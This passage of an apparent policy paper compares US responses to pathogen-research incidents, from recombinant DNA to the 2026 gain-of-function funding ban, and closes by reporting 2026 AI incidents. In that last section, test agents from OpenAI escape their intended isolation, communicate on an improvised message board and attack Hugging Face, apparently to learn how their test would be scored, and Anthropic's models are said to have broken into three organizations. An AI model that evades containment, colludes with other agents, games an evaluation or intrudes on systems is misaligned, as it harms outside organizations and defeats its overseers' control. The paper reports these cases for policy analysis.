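The paper then compares the pandemic with each part of Birkland's definition. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it wasn't sudden from an American point of view. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, about two months before the first known community spread in the United States in late February. It also struck the whole world instead of one place or group. Officials knew about it before most of the public did. The CDC activated its emergency management structure on January 7, one day after the New York Times first covered the outbreak, and widespread coverage began only in February and March.

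Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief act. The laws funded relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programs. None was meant to prevent another pandemic. In one example of instrumental learning, Congress changed the terms of a loan program after small businesses complained that it was too rigid.

DeLeo and colleagues suggest classifying such events by how fast cases accumulate and how long the effects last. An earthquake is fast and short, while COVID-19 was fast and long, and they think an event like COVID-19 can open several policy windows. They also expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded, perhaps on the scale of the changes after September 11. That expectation was too optimistic for pathogen research. Their data end before the virus's origin became a major issue in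 Congress, so they couldn't consider how the dispute would affect later windows.

### What people disagree about

The case for a natural origin starts with the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the market or lived near it. Chinese scientists found genetic material from the virus in samples from the stalls, and some also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. The first SARS virus had reached people through the animal trade in 2002. But nobody has found an animal infected before the outbreak, and a crowded market could also have spread an infection that a person brought in.

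The case for a laboratory-related origin starts from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading center for research on bat coronaviruses, which did some of that work under fairly modest precautions. The bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives live hundreds of miles from Wuhan. In 2018 the institute joined an American organization, EcoHealth Alliance, in a grant application that proposed adding a feature called a furin cleavage site to bat coronaviruses, but the Pentagon's research agency rejected it. The COVID-19 virus has such a site and its closest known relatives don't, although some other coronaviruses have acquired one naturally. No public evidence shows that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak. An accident could also have happened without engineering, if a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting samples.

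American intelligence agencies are divided on the origin of the virus. In a report declassified in June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favored natural exposure with low confidence. The FBI favored a laboratory-related origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy with low confidence. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. In April 2025, the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin.

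WHO's expert group reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence pointed to spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided information the group had requested about early patients, market animals and the safety of laboratories in Wuhan. In a 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey of 168 scientists and other specialists, respondents put the probability of a natural origin at 77 percent on average, but about one in five thought some other origin at least as likely.

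### Two problems, two sets of solutions

Many politicians saw a possible laboratory origin of the pandemic as an argument against gain-of-function research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the older debate about risky experiments grew sharper as politicians questioned where the virus had come from. The link to American research policy was stronger because NIH had paid for some coronavirus research in Wuhan through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance. Congress could therefore hold American officials responsible for funding a Chinese laboratory that it had no power to regulate.

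People who thought the virus came from animals had different proposals. China banned the eating of most wild land animals in February 2020. Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Preventing Future Pandemics Act, a bill against markets that sell live wild animals as food. Others wanted better surveillance, faster vaccines and stronger public health agencies. This camp's main international success was the pandemic agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations.

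Some of these solutions conflicted. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million program to find unknown viruses in wild animals before they reached people. People who mostly feared natural spillover saw this as prevention. Their critics thought that collecting thousands of unknown viruses and bringing them into laboratories might cause the next pandemic. The agency ended the program in 2023.

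Birkland suggests that ambiguity can help a coalition, but this seems to hold only when the competing explanations support the same measure. People on either side of the origin dispute could accept closer review of a few dangerous experiments. They would find it harder to agree on whether to expand virus collection, and neither side had reason to put the other's favorite reform first.

People can also support limits on research without taking a side on the origin of COVID-19. Marc Lipsitch had been arguing for such limits since well before 2019. Laboratories could still be unsafe if the virus had a natural origin, and a leak would not prove that every experiment labeled gain-of-function is dangerous. But Congress would find a pandemic that began in a laboratory much more persuasive than an estimate of accident rates.

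### The statute of 2022

The first new rules on pathogen research came from the PREVENT Pandemics Act, written by Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr. Burr had also sponsored the select agent bill of 2008, which failed. In December 2022, Congress passed most of the new act by attaching it to the bill that funded the federal government for the coming year.

Section 2315 required the White House science office to review federal policies on research with enhanced pathogens and keep them up to date. It also barred HHS from funding foreign organizations' research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern, meaning countries the US government regards as security threats. Other sections gave the NSABB a statutory basis and created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Both camps could therefore find something they wanted in the act.

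An earlier version of the bill would have created an independent task force to investigate the pandemic, including its origin, somewhat like the commission on the September 11 attacks. Negotiators left the task force out of the final bill, so Congress agreed on a response without agreeing to investigate the cause. The statute left the executive branch to decide which experiments were too dangerous, which allowed two presidents to use the law in very different ways.

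### Broader review under President Biden

The NSABB began re-examining the 2017 framework in January 2020, before most Americans had heard of the new virus. The pandemic interrupted the review, which the government restarted in 2022. The board's advice is therefore hard to attribute entirely to COVID-19, although the pandemic surely made more people care about it.

In early 2023 the board recommended reviewing more experiments. The framework applied to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and the board thought this could miss moderately transmissible and virulent pathogens that could still do severe damage. It also recommended ending the framework's automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development, and extending the separate policy on dual-use research beyond its list of 15 agents.

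The White House published the resulting policy in May 2024. It combined the two kinds of review and applied them across the funding agencies. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a summary of reporting in *Science*, attributes the new rules to the pandemic and to concerns about American-funded research in Wuhan, and describes them as narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

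Scientists on both sides of the older debate were fairly satisfied. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller. He found it clearer than the old guidance, but complained that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Scientists who had warned against impeding useful research were also largely optimistic.

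### A state ban and a Senate bill

Florida went further than the federal government in 2023, when it banned any research in the state that is likely to create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The ban applies regardless of who funds the research, so it covers the private laboratories that federal policy leaves out. But researchers can do the same work in another state, and the ban probably stopped few planned projects.

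Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a prominent supporter of the laboratory-leak explanation, introduced the Risky Research Review Act in July 2024. It would create an independent board of scientists and security specialists, and no agency could fund high-risk research without the board's approval. A Senate committee approved the bill that autumn, but the full Senate did not vote on it before the session ended. Paul then became chairman of the committee and reintroduced the bill in 2025.

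The bill would make the review harder for a future president to abolish, but like the existing rules it would mainly control federal money.

### Executive Order 14292 and the forty projects

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, one day before the Biden administration's 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order criticized the previous administration for allowing dangerous research at home and paying for it in China. It suspended funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than a year.

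The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other researchers worried that its vague, broad wording could stop experiments with high potential benefits and little risk.

NIH then asked its staff and grantees to identify projects that might fall under the order. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, dates the resulting pause to June 2025. The pause covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) ("New US rules on high-risk pathogen research spark controversy in the scientific community").

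The tuberculosis projects show how far the government had moved from the concerns of 2014, when the funding pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. Research on drug resistance could still be dangerous, since a resistant strain is much harder to treat, but an accident would not resemble the fast-spreading pandemic that people had originally feared from gain-of-function research. Huxiu reports that officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

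### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement, dated July 20, 2026, applies a two-part test. An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening the body's useful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine
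- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

Wain-Hobson observes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven items on the new policy's list appeared in the Fink report of 2004. The 2012 policy used a similar list, but only to require reviews for 15 agents. The new policy covers any biological agent and denies funding. Officials therefore coupled COVID-19 to a solution that was mostly an old list with stronger consequences.

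The policy sorts research into four categories:

| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce a listed outcome and serious consequences | Allowed only after national review to make sure that it is not in the prohibited category |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
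| Other research that could pose a threat, in a foreign country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the risk and of the institution's oversight |

The clause about consequences narrows the test considerably. Scientists who test vaccines, for example, often adapt a virus to infect mice, which changes the species it can infect. If the first half of the test were enough, the government would have to stop funding this routine technique. The policy's examples of serious consequences include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and large losses in agricultural trade.

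Under a footnote, officials must also weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against the harm it might do. The prohibition is thus less absolute than it appears, because someone has to judge risks and benefits before deciding whether an experiment is prohibited. Different reviewers could classify the same experiment differently.

Computer-based research is less restricted. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents unless an institution or person of concern takes part. If they propose to make one of these agents, the restrictions apply. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and artificial intelligence.

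### The national review body

If an agency is interested in funding a potentially dangerous project, the scientist and the institution's panel must expand their first assessment into a full one and add a plan to reduce the risks. The national review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. It can work faster in a public health emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

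The body's members will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest and must publish an annual report on their recommendations. They may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their projects raise no concern. These audits could catch the kind of proposal that officials may have missed under the 2017 framework.

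The body should be more independent than the earlier arrangement, in which NIH both funded research and managed much of its review. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill, and NIH's conflict of interest is a reasonable answer. The new body is officially an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the funding agencies establish it and government officials will sit on it. The funding agency also makes the final decision, whereas the decisions of the board in Paul's bill would bind the agencies.

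Scientists need a risk mitigation plan to win approval for potentially dangerous research, but under the policy's definitions, such a plan is "not a plan on how to allow for the performance" of that research. This probably means that scientists must redesign the experiment until it is no longer potentially dangerous. If so, the reviewable category would permit much less research than the table suggests.

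If a funded experiment unexpectedly starts to meet the definition of dangerous research, the rules require the scientist to stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report such a result can lead to the same five-year loss of funding as a deliberate violation. A researcher could therefore lose their main source of funding over an honest misjudgment, though agencies may choose to be lenient.

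Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue detailed guidance. A different section allows 180 days for guidance, until January 2027. News coverage into the autumn mentioned neither the guidance nor a working review body, so the 40 projects apparently remained suspended.

According to the policy, stopping privately funded work of this kind would still require a new statute. An interagency group will consider possible laws and regulations.

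### Why even some supporters object

The U.S. Government says the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), Lipsitch said it could turn out to be anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall, who had been hopeful about the 2024 policy, thought the new one was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

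The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) complained that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous while the penalties are high. This combination is the most serious problem, because scientists can make reasonable guesses about an unclear rule when the penalty is small, but a university that could lose all its grants over a wrong guess has reason to forbid anything close to the line. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, institutions must check all of their life sciences research, including work that nobody had thought risky.

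CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, preferred spending on better facilities and training to prohibiting research. Better training would help with mistakes like those at CDC in 2014, but it would do less about an experiment that is dangerous even when everyone follows the rules.

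Supporters of the policy doubt that the country will lose much. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, asks critics for one example of dangerous, rather than ordinary, gain-of-function research that helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. The challenge is fair, and the experts GAO consulted were evenly split on a similar question. But it depends on telling the two kinds of research apart in advance, which critics say the policy fails to do.

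Clearer guidance could fix part of this. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for each part of the definition. These criteria would make decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to choose how much risk is acceptable.

### The pandemic or the election

The pandemic made dangerous research a national issue, but the 2024 election better explains the ban on funding it. Presidents Biden and Trump faced the same pandemic and the same unresolved question about its origin, but Biden's administration broadened the existing reviews, while Trump's administration prohibited funding. No new laboratory accident in early 2025 accounts for the difference. The CIA had changed its view of the origin that January, but a low-confidence judgment is hardly enough to explain the ban.

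The timing also favors the election as the explanation. Section 2315 passed within three years of the first American cases, not far outside the period in which Birkland usually looks for an event's effects. The executive order came more than five years after those cases but less than four months into a new presidency. Jay Bhattacharya, the new director of NIH, said the 2026 policy fulfilled a pledge he made at his confirmation hearing. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, likewise writes that "nothing much happened" after COVID-19 until a new team arrived at NIH in 2025. That understates the statute and the Biden policy, but he supports the ban and so has little obvious reason to play down the pandemic's effect.

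The pandemic nevertheless influenced who was on that team. Bhattacharya became widely known as a critic of lockdowns. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had written the book *The Wuhan Cover-Up*. A newsletter article sympathetic to Kennedy, *Trump Bans Most But Not All ‘Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research’*, notes that the administration released the policy as Paul's committee was preparing to question Anthony Fauci about COVID-19's origin. Voters may also have played a part. Polls in 2023 found that about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had probably come from a laboratory, so the national mood was favorable even though experts were divided.

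COVID-19 fits poorly with Kingdon's claim that the streams are largely independent. It began as a problem, and its aftermath then changed the politics by bringing people with strong views about its origin into government. A disputed cause may therefore delay an event's effect until one side of the dispute wins power. The next president could replace the ban in the same way, without any new evidence from Wuhan.

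## What separates statutes from guidelines and pauses

A good explanation of why some of the six episodes led to statutes has to fit all six, because the episodes differ in so many ways that almost any explanation fits two or three of them.

### The six episodes side by side

The table applies the features from Kingdon, Birkland and their successors. It also includes one that is not in the theory, whether people blamed a criminal from outside science. Each entry describes the situation when the government chose its response, so the anthrax letters count as an outsider's crime, although the FBI later blamed a government scientist.

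| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Plague order, 1995–96 | Anthrax letters, 2001–02 | Ferret papers, 2011–13 | Laboratory accidents, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden event | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Visible harm | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Public and officials learned together | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Agreed cause | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
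| Criminal outsider blamed | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ready solution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak opposition to a statute | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Mixed |
| Legislative vehicle | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, in 2022 |
| Strongest federal rule | Funding condition | Statute with criminal penalties | Statutes with criminal penalties | Funding condition | Funding pause | Statute on research policy; ban on federal funding |

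Some entries are debatable. Congress never came close to legislating on the ferret papers, so nobody knows how strongly scientists would have opposed a bill. Opposition after COVID-19 depended on the proposal. Section 2315 offered something to both sides of the dispute over the virus's origin, while Senator Paul's proposed review board never reached a vote in the full Senate.

The bottom row also includes two very different kinds of statute. The select agent statutes, which are harder to explain, bind private laboratories and carry prison terms, while section 2315 covers only the government's own policies and funding.

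### Why no single cause is enough

The number of people a pathogen has killed predicts very little about whether a statute will follow. Congress created new crimes after an order for plague bacteria that hurt nobody, while COVID-19 led mostly to funding rules. Deaths from another cause can still help a pathogen law pass. In 1996, the Oklahoma City bombing gave Congress an urgent bill to which a proposal on pathogens could be added.

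Agreement on an incident's cause also fails to explain which incidents led to statutes. Everyone accepted CDC's account of its accidents in 2014, but the White House imposed only a funding pause. By contrast, President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act before anyone knew who had mailed the anthrax, and Congress passed section 2315 while intelligence agencies still disagreed about where COVID-19 had come from.

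All six episodes had a ready solution, so its presence cannot explain why their outcomes differed. A ready solution may still be necessary for any rule, but these episodes can't show whether it is, because each led to a rule.

Criminal statutes came in exactly the cases where a criminal outsider was blamed. The political science concept of a valence issue, which *Punctuated Equilibrium* defines as one with only one legitimate position, helps explain why. Keeping plague away from white supremacists is a valence issue, while the proper containment level for a flu experiment is not. But having an outsider to blame was not enough on its own, since Congress did not ban unjustified possession until 2001.

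Weak opposition also matches, although its effect is hard to separate from that of Harris being an outsider, since scientists had little wish to defend him. The government also worked to keep opposition weak. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how officials consulted microbiologists in 1996. Stephen Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the committee that designed the transfer rules, so he has some interest in presenting the process favorably. On March 12, the day Hatch introduced his bill, CDC staff discussed the plan with a task force of the American Society for Microbiology. The society later asked more than 11,000 members to comment on the draft rules, and CDC adopted many of their suggestions. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. The survey cannot show what scientists thought in 1996, but it suggests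 that their complaints were mostly about cost and paperwork.

The role of the legislative vehicle is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as one. Congress has to fund the government every year, and section 2315 passed as part of a spending bill. If any spending bill counts, a vehicle was available in every episode. Availability distinguishes the episodes only if a vehicle must be an urgent bill on a related subject, managed by people who want the new provision. By that standard, the antiterrorism bills of 1996 and 2001 were much better vehicles than an ordinary spending bill. But this definition is somewhat suspect because it has been narrowed to fit the evidence.

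### Causes in combination

Three conditions together best explain when Congress creates new crimes: people blame an outsider, scientists do not resist strongly, and an urgent related bill is already moving. Failed proposals would further test this explanation, but the table leaves most of them out.

The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 and 1978 had none of these advantages. Neither did the security bills introduced in Congress in 2008 and 2009, at least after the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an insider.

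The Justice Department's 1999 proposal to punish unauthorized possession is the most informative failure because, with a notorious outsider and only mild opposition, it lacked little besides an urgent bill. September 11 produced such a bill but also much more fear, so it is impossible to say whether the bill mattered on its own.

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 is an exception because it passed without being attached to an unrelated bill. One likely reason is what the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis calls proximity, meaning that a problem directly affects the people making the decision. Signé lists it among four conditions that help an issue reach the agenda. One of the anthrax letters had arrived in the Senate majority leader's office. Investigators had also run into the gap in the law. According to Morse, the FBI asked CDC for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, especially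 the Ames strain used in the attacks. The list was probably incomplete because the 1996 rules covered only transfers.

Section 2315 is another exception, since it involved no criminal outsider and no agreed cause, but it imposed few requirements on anyone outside the government. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 and Florida's ban of 2023 are more serious exceptions, because both bound private laboratories and neither followed a crime. A city council or state legislature is easier to persuade than Congress, so the joint explanation probably applies only to federal law.

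### A change in who decides

Punctuated equilibrium theory, the source of the idea of a policy monopoly, suggests that large changes come when an issue moves to people who see it differently. For example, in the 1960s environmental groups kept losing decisions in part of the federal government. They appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved, and in 1969 Congress passed a law that gave the groups better access to the courts.

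The history of pathogen oversight fits this quite well. In 1996 the Senate Judiciary Committee, which deals with crime, took up the plague order. After the anthrax letters, security officials gained a lasting role. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of American and South Korean institutions, describes how the new homeland security community adopted biodefense. The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 organizations, which had about 180,000 staff in total. In 2012, by contrast, NIH and its advisers did much of the work on the ferret papers, and the result was a review policy.

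The theory is less convincing about how much control the experts lost in 1996. Judiciary Committee members wrote the penalties, but Congress left most of the technical decisions to the experts. CDC and other agencies had designed the system for transfers, and microbiologists helped choose the 42 agents and toxins on the first list.

Punctuated equilibrium puts less weight on the event than Kingdon's framework does, and more on what happens afterwards. Kingdon expects a window to close soon, while Baumgartner and Jones expect a change to last if new people keep control. The select agent program has operated for more than twenty years and still requires security checks on individuals, which is evidence for their view. Officials have repeatedly rewritten the gain-of-function policies, which suggests that no side has gained lasting control of them.

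### Coalitions that outlast events

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework, beginning in the late 1980s, to explain contests of that kind. In this framework, officials, researchers, activists and journalists form coalitions around shared beliefs and compete for a decade or more. An event seldom changes their basic beliefs, but it can change policy by giving one coalition more money, public support or control of the government. Policy can also change when coalitions learn from evidence or negotiate a compromise. Birkland notes that this framework and punctuated equilibrium both now include focusing events, so they differ mainly in the effects they attribute to an event.

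This explains the period since 2011 better than any single event does. Richard Ebright and others opposed these experiments well before the pandemic, and supporters were just as consistent. Policy changed most when an election put people who already opposed the research in charge of it. The camps overlapped somewhat, though, since Michael Imperiale signed both sides' statements in 2014.

The framework is much less useful for explaining 1996. Coalitions matter when respectable people disagree for a long time, and Harris's plague order gave them little to disagree about. No established coalition was defending mail-order sales of plague, and Congress passed section 511 within a year of his order.

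### Diffuse risk or immediate threat

Kelle and Dando explain the history by how people describe the danger. They use securitization theory, which Barry Buzan and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. In that theory, a danger becomes a security problem only when somebody with authority claims that it threatens the survival of something valuable and an audience accepts the claim. The government can then take measures that it could not justify in ordinary politics.

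Later scholars divided this process into two forms. In "riskification", people treat a danger as diffuse and manage it through assessments, training and oversight. In "threatification", they treat it as immediate and demand drastic action. Kelle and Dando classify the Fink report, the NSABB's 2007 framework and the influenza policies that led up to the 2024 rules as riskification. They classify the response to the dispute over COVID-19's origin as threatification.

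Their main evidence for the change is a Senate hearing in June 2024 and Executive Order 14292, issued the following year. At the hearing, Ebright argued that the virus had come from a research-related incident. He and Senator Mitt Romney of Utah agreed that scientists should not regulate themselves in this area and that federal rules needed the force of law. The order then warned that unregulated research could cause widespread death and damage national security.

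The distinction helps explain why, without a new laboratory accident, policy moved from reviewing experiments to prohibiting them. It also helps explain why expert bodies, whose scientists know more about failed air filters than about terrorists' plans, usually recommend milder measures. Kelle and Dando cite Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall's account of the NSABB's discussions of the ferret papers. The board was supposed to consider deliberate misuse, but its attention drifted toward accidents, partly because its members lacked the information to estimate how likely an attack was.

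The distinction predicts how strict a rule will be better than it predicts the rule's legal form. The president who treated the research as an immediate threat used an executive order and funding conditions, and no statute has followed. The method is also somewhat circular. Kelle and Dando count policies and resources as part of the evidence for how officials saw the danger, so a strict rule helps to show that officials saw a threat, which is then used to explain the rule.

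Perceived danger alone does not easily explain what happened in the years after the anthrax letters. Congress created new crimes in 2001 and 2002. The Fink committee first met in April 2002, when fear of bioterrorism was still high, yet it recommended that scientists largely govern themselves. The obvious difference is who was deciding, but Congress and the committee were also considering different behavior. Congress was mainly concerned with who could possess pathogens, and the committee with research and publication.

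### Money that the executive already controls

The simplest explanation is that presidents and agencies rarely need Congress to control scientists who depend on federal grants. They can change the conditions of the grant, which is faster than passing a law and does not require a majority. But Larry Wayne Harris had no grant, and to punish someone like him for possessing plague, the government needed Congress to make possession a crime.

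This explanation fits all six episodes surprisingly well. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam but needed American money. It also accounts for the response to Ivins, if we extend it from money to the regulatory powers that Congress had granted in 2002.

The German case provides some support. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after the attacks of 2001, according to Morse, and relied on biosafety laws going back to the Reich Epidemic Act of 1900, which required state licenses for work with dangerous pathogens. A country that already has a licensing system has less need of a new statute. But Germany had suffered only anthrax hoaxes, and Morse cites Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, as saying that Germans saw bioterrorism mostly as a public health problem. Kelle and Dando's distinction would therefore also lead us to expect no new law, so the German case doesn't show which explanation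 is better.

The institutional explanation does not account for the gap in oversight of private research, which officials have known about since 1976. If Congress legislated wherever grant conditions fell short, it would have passed the recombinant DNA bills or something like them. The explanation therefore shows when a statute is unnecessary, but predicting when Congress will pass one also requires looking at political conditions. The combined explanation, which seems stronger than any of its rivals alone, is that the government first uses the powers it has, and Congress adds criminal law when those powers cannot reach an unpopular outsider and either an urgent bill or a direct attack makes delay difficult.

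A hypothetical accident would make these accounts easier to tell apart. Suppose a federally funded laboratory released a flu virus that killed forty people in an American city, and everyone agreed on what had gone wrong.

- The institutional explanation predicts new funding conditions, because the laboratory takes federal money.
- Punctuated equilibrium predicts a large and lasting change only if people outside the health agencies take over the issue.
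- The advocacy coalition framework predicts that the outcome will depend on which coalition gains power, with few people changing sides.
- Kelle and Dando's distinction predicts severe restrictions if political leaders persuade their audience that the danger is immediate.
- The joint explanation predicts no criminal statute, because the culprits would be scientists with colleagues to defend them.

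### China after SARS and COVID-19

China is a useful check on the American pattern because it regulated laboratories after accidents. The comparison is imperfect because China's national legislature seldom faces the open, organized opposition that can stop a bill in Congress.

SARS escaped from high-containment laboratories six times after the 2003 epidemic, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Four of the escapes were from one laboratory in Beijing. On November 12, 2004, the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a regulation on laboratories that handle pathogens. *Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations* (2014) describes the regulation as the country's main framework for laboratory biosafety.

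*China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (Zhang, 2026) attributes the stronger oversight to the SARS epidemic and to related laboratory infections and leaks. The regulation divided pathogens into four risk groups and classed two of them as highly pathogenic. Over the following 15 years, ministries added detailed rules on matters such as building laboratories, transporting samples and disposing of waste. As in the American episodes, some of the preparation came earlier, when the health ministry issued general biosafety guidelines for laboratories in 2002.

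The American pattern would have led us to expect a weaker measure than the one China adopted in 2004, because no criminal outsider was involved. Institutional differences explain the measure better. Zhang divides Chinese rules into three levels: laws passed by the National People's Congress, regulations, and ministerial rules. The 2004 measure is a regulation, the middle level, so the cabinet could adopt it without the legislature. An American president has no equally general power to regulate private laboratories and has to rely on existing statutes or federal funding.

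China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 is a full statute, and work on it began before COVID-19. Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* reports that Li Zhanshu, who chaired the legislature's Standing Committee, held a symposium on the law in July 2019. The legislature reviewed a first draft that October, before anyone had reported the new disease. On February 14, 2020, President Xi Jinping called for the law "as soon as possible", according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. The Standing Committee adopted it on October 17. The law firm Covington's briefing *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020) gives its effective date as April 15, 2021.

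The pandemic therefore sped up a bill that was already moving, just as the Oklahoma City bombing sped up President Clinton's. Cao, in *China's evolving biosafety/biosecurity legislations*, likewise finds several reasons for the faster pace, including growing international attention to the subject and the emergence of diseases linked to animals. The law's supporters didn't need an outsider to blame. They also didn't have to agree on how COVID-19 began, because the law covers epidemics, laboratories, invasive species and bioterrorism, among other subjects. Section 2315 benefited from similar breadth.

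The law also shows that not every statute is a strong rule. The Jamestown Foundation finds that it contains little on enforcement and does not clearly define laboratory safety procedures. A technician might notice the 2004 regulation and the ministries' rules much more than this law.

Terrorism has influenced Chinese rules as well. In November 2001 the trade ministry issued an urgent notice about anthrax arriving by international express mail, and export controls on dual-use biological agents followed in 2002. China's Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires strict control of pathogens. But accidents and epidemics also led to binding rules in China, and this is its biggest difference from the US federal government.

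Other countries may share this difference, but accidents outside the United States may still lead to binding rules. Britain strengthened the role of its Health and Safety Executive after the Pirbright escape. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* dates Singapore's statute on biological agents and toxins to 2005. Two years earlier, a graduate student there had caught SARS while working with a contaminated sample of West Nile virus, though the student infected nobody else. The timing alone does not show that the accident caused the law.

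### How little six episodes can prove

Six episodes are few enough for a convincing pattern to appear by chance. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of the eight features in the table was present in each episode. A given feature would be present in the two episodes that led to criminal statutes, and in none of the others, with a probability of 1/64. The chance that at least one of the eight would match this way is 1 − (63/64)⁸, or about 12 percent. A chance match is much more likely when features are combined. Eight features form 28 pairs, and a given pair would be present together in only the two statute episodes with a probability of (1/4)² × (3/4)⁴, or about 2 percent. Two such tables would therefore contain, on average, roughly one accidental match between them.

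The features differ from coin tosses because the histories give reasons why an outsider or an urgent bill should matter. But those histories also influenced the choice of features. The criminal outsider was included because of the events of 1996 and 2001, so its perfect match with those episodes is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Someone who didn't know the outcomes might also code the doubtful entries differently, particularly those on opposition.

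The six episodes are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than cases from six separate countries would. The NIH Guidelines of 1976 gave later officials a model for controlling research through grants, and the Fink report's list of experiments reappeared in 2012 and 2026. Some of the same people took part decades apart. Edward Kennedy, for example, sponsored both the strictest recombinant DNA bill of 1977 and the select agent bill of 2008.

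The joint explanation would be wrong if Congress made it a crime for private laboratories to perform certain experiments after an accident by respected scientists, with no attack and no urgent bill to help the measure pass.

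## The AI incidents of 2026 measured against the pattern

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. AI agents are programs in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, its competitor Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations. In September the public learned of a case in Australia. Nobody appears to have died or been physically injured in any of these incidents. If AI policy works like pathogen policy, the incidents should have led mainly to pauses, inquiries and voluntary commitments.

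### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what they could do. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would be scored.

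The event was sudden for the public, but the problem had been building inside OpenAI for two months. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing three days later.

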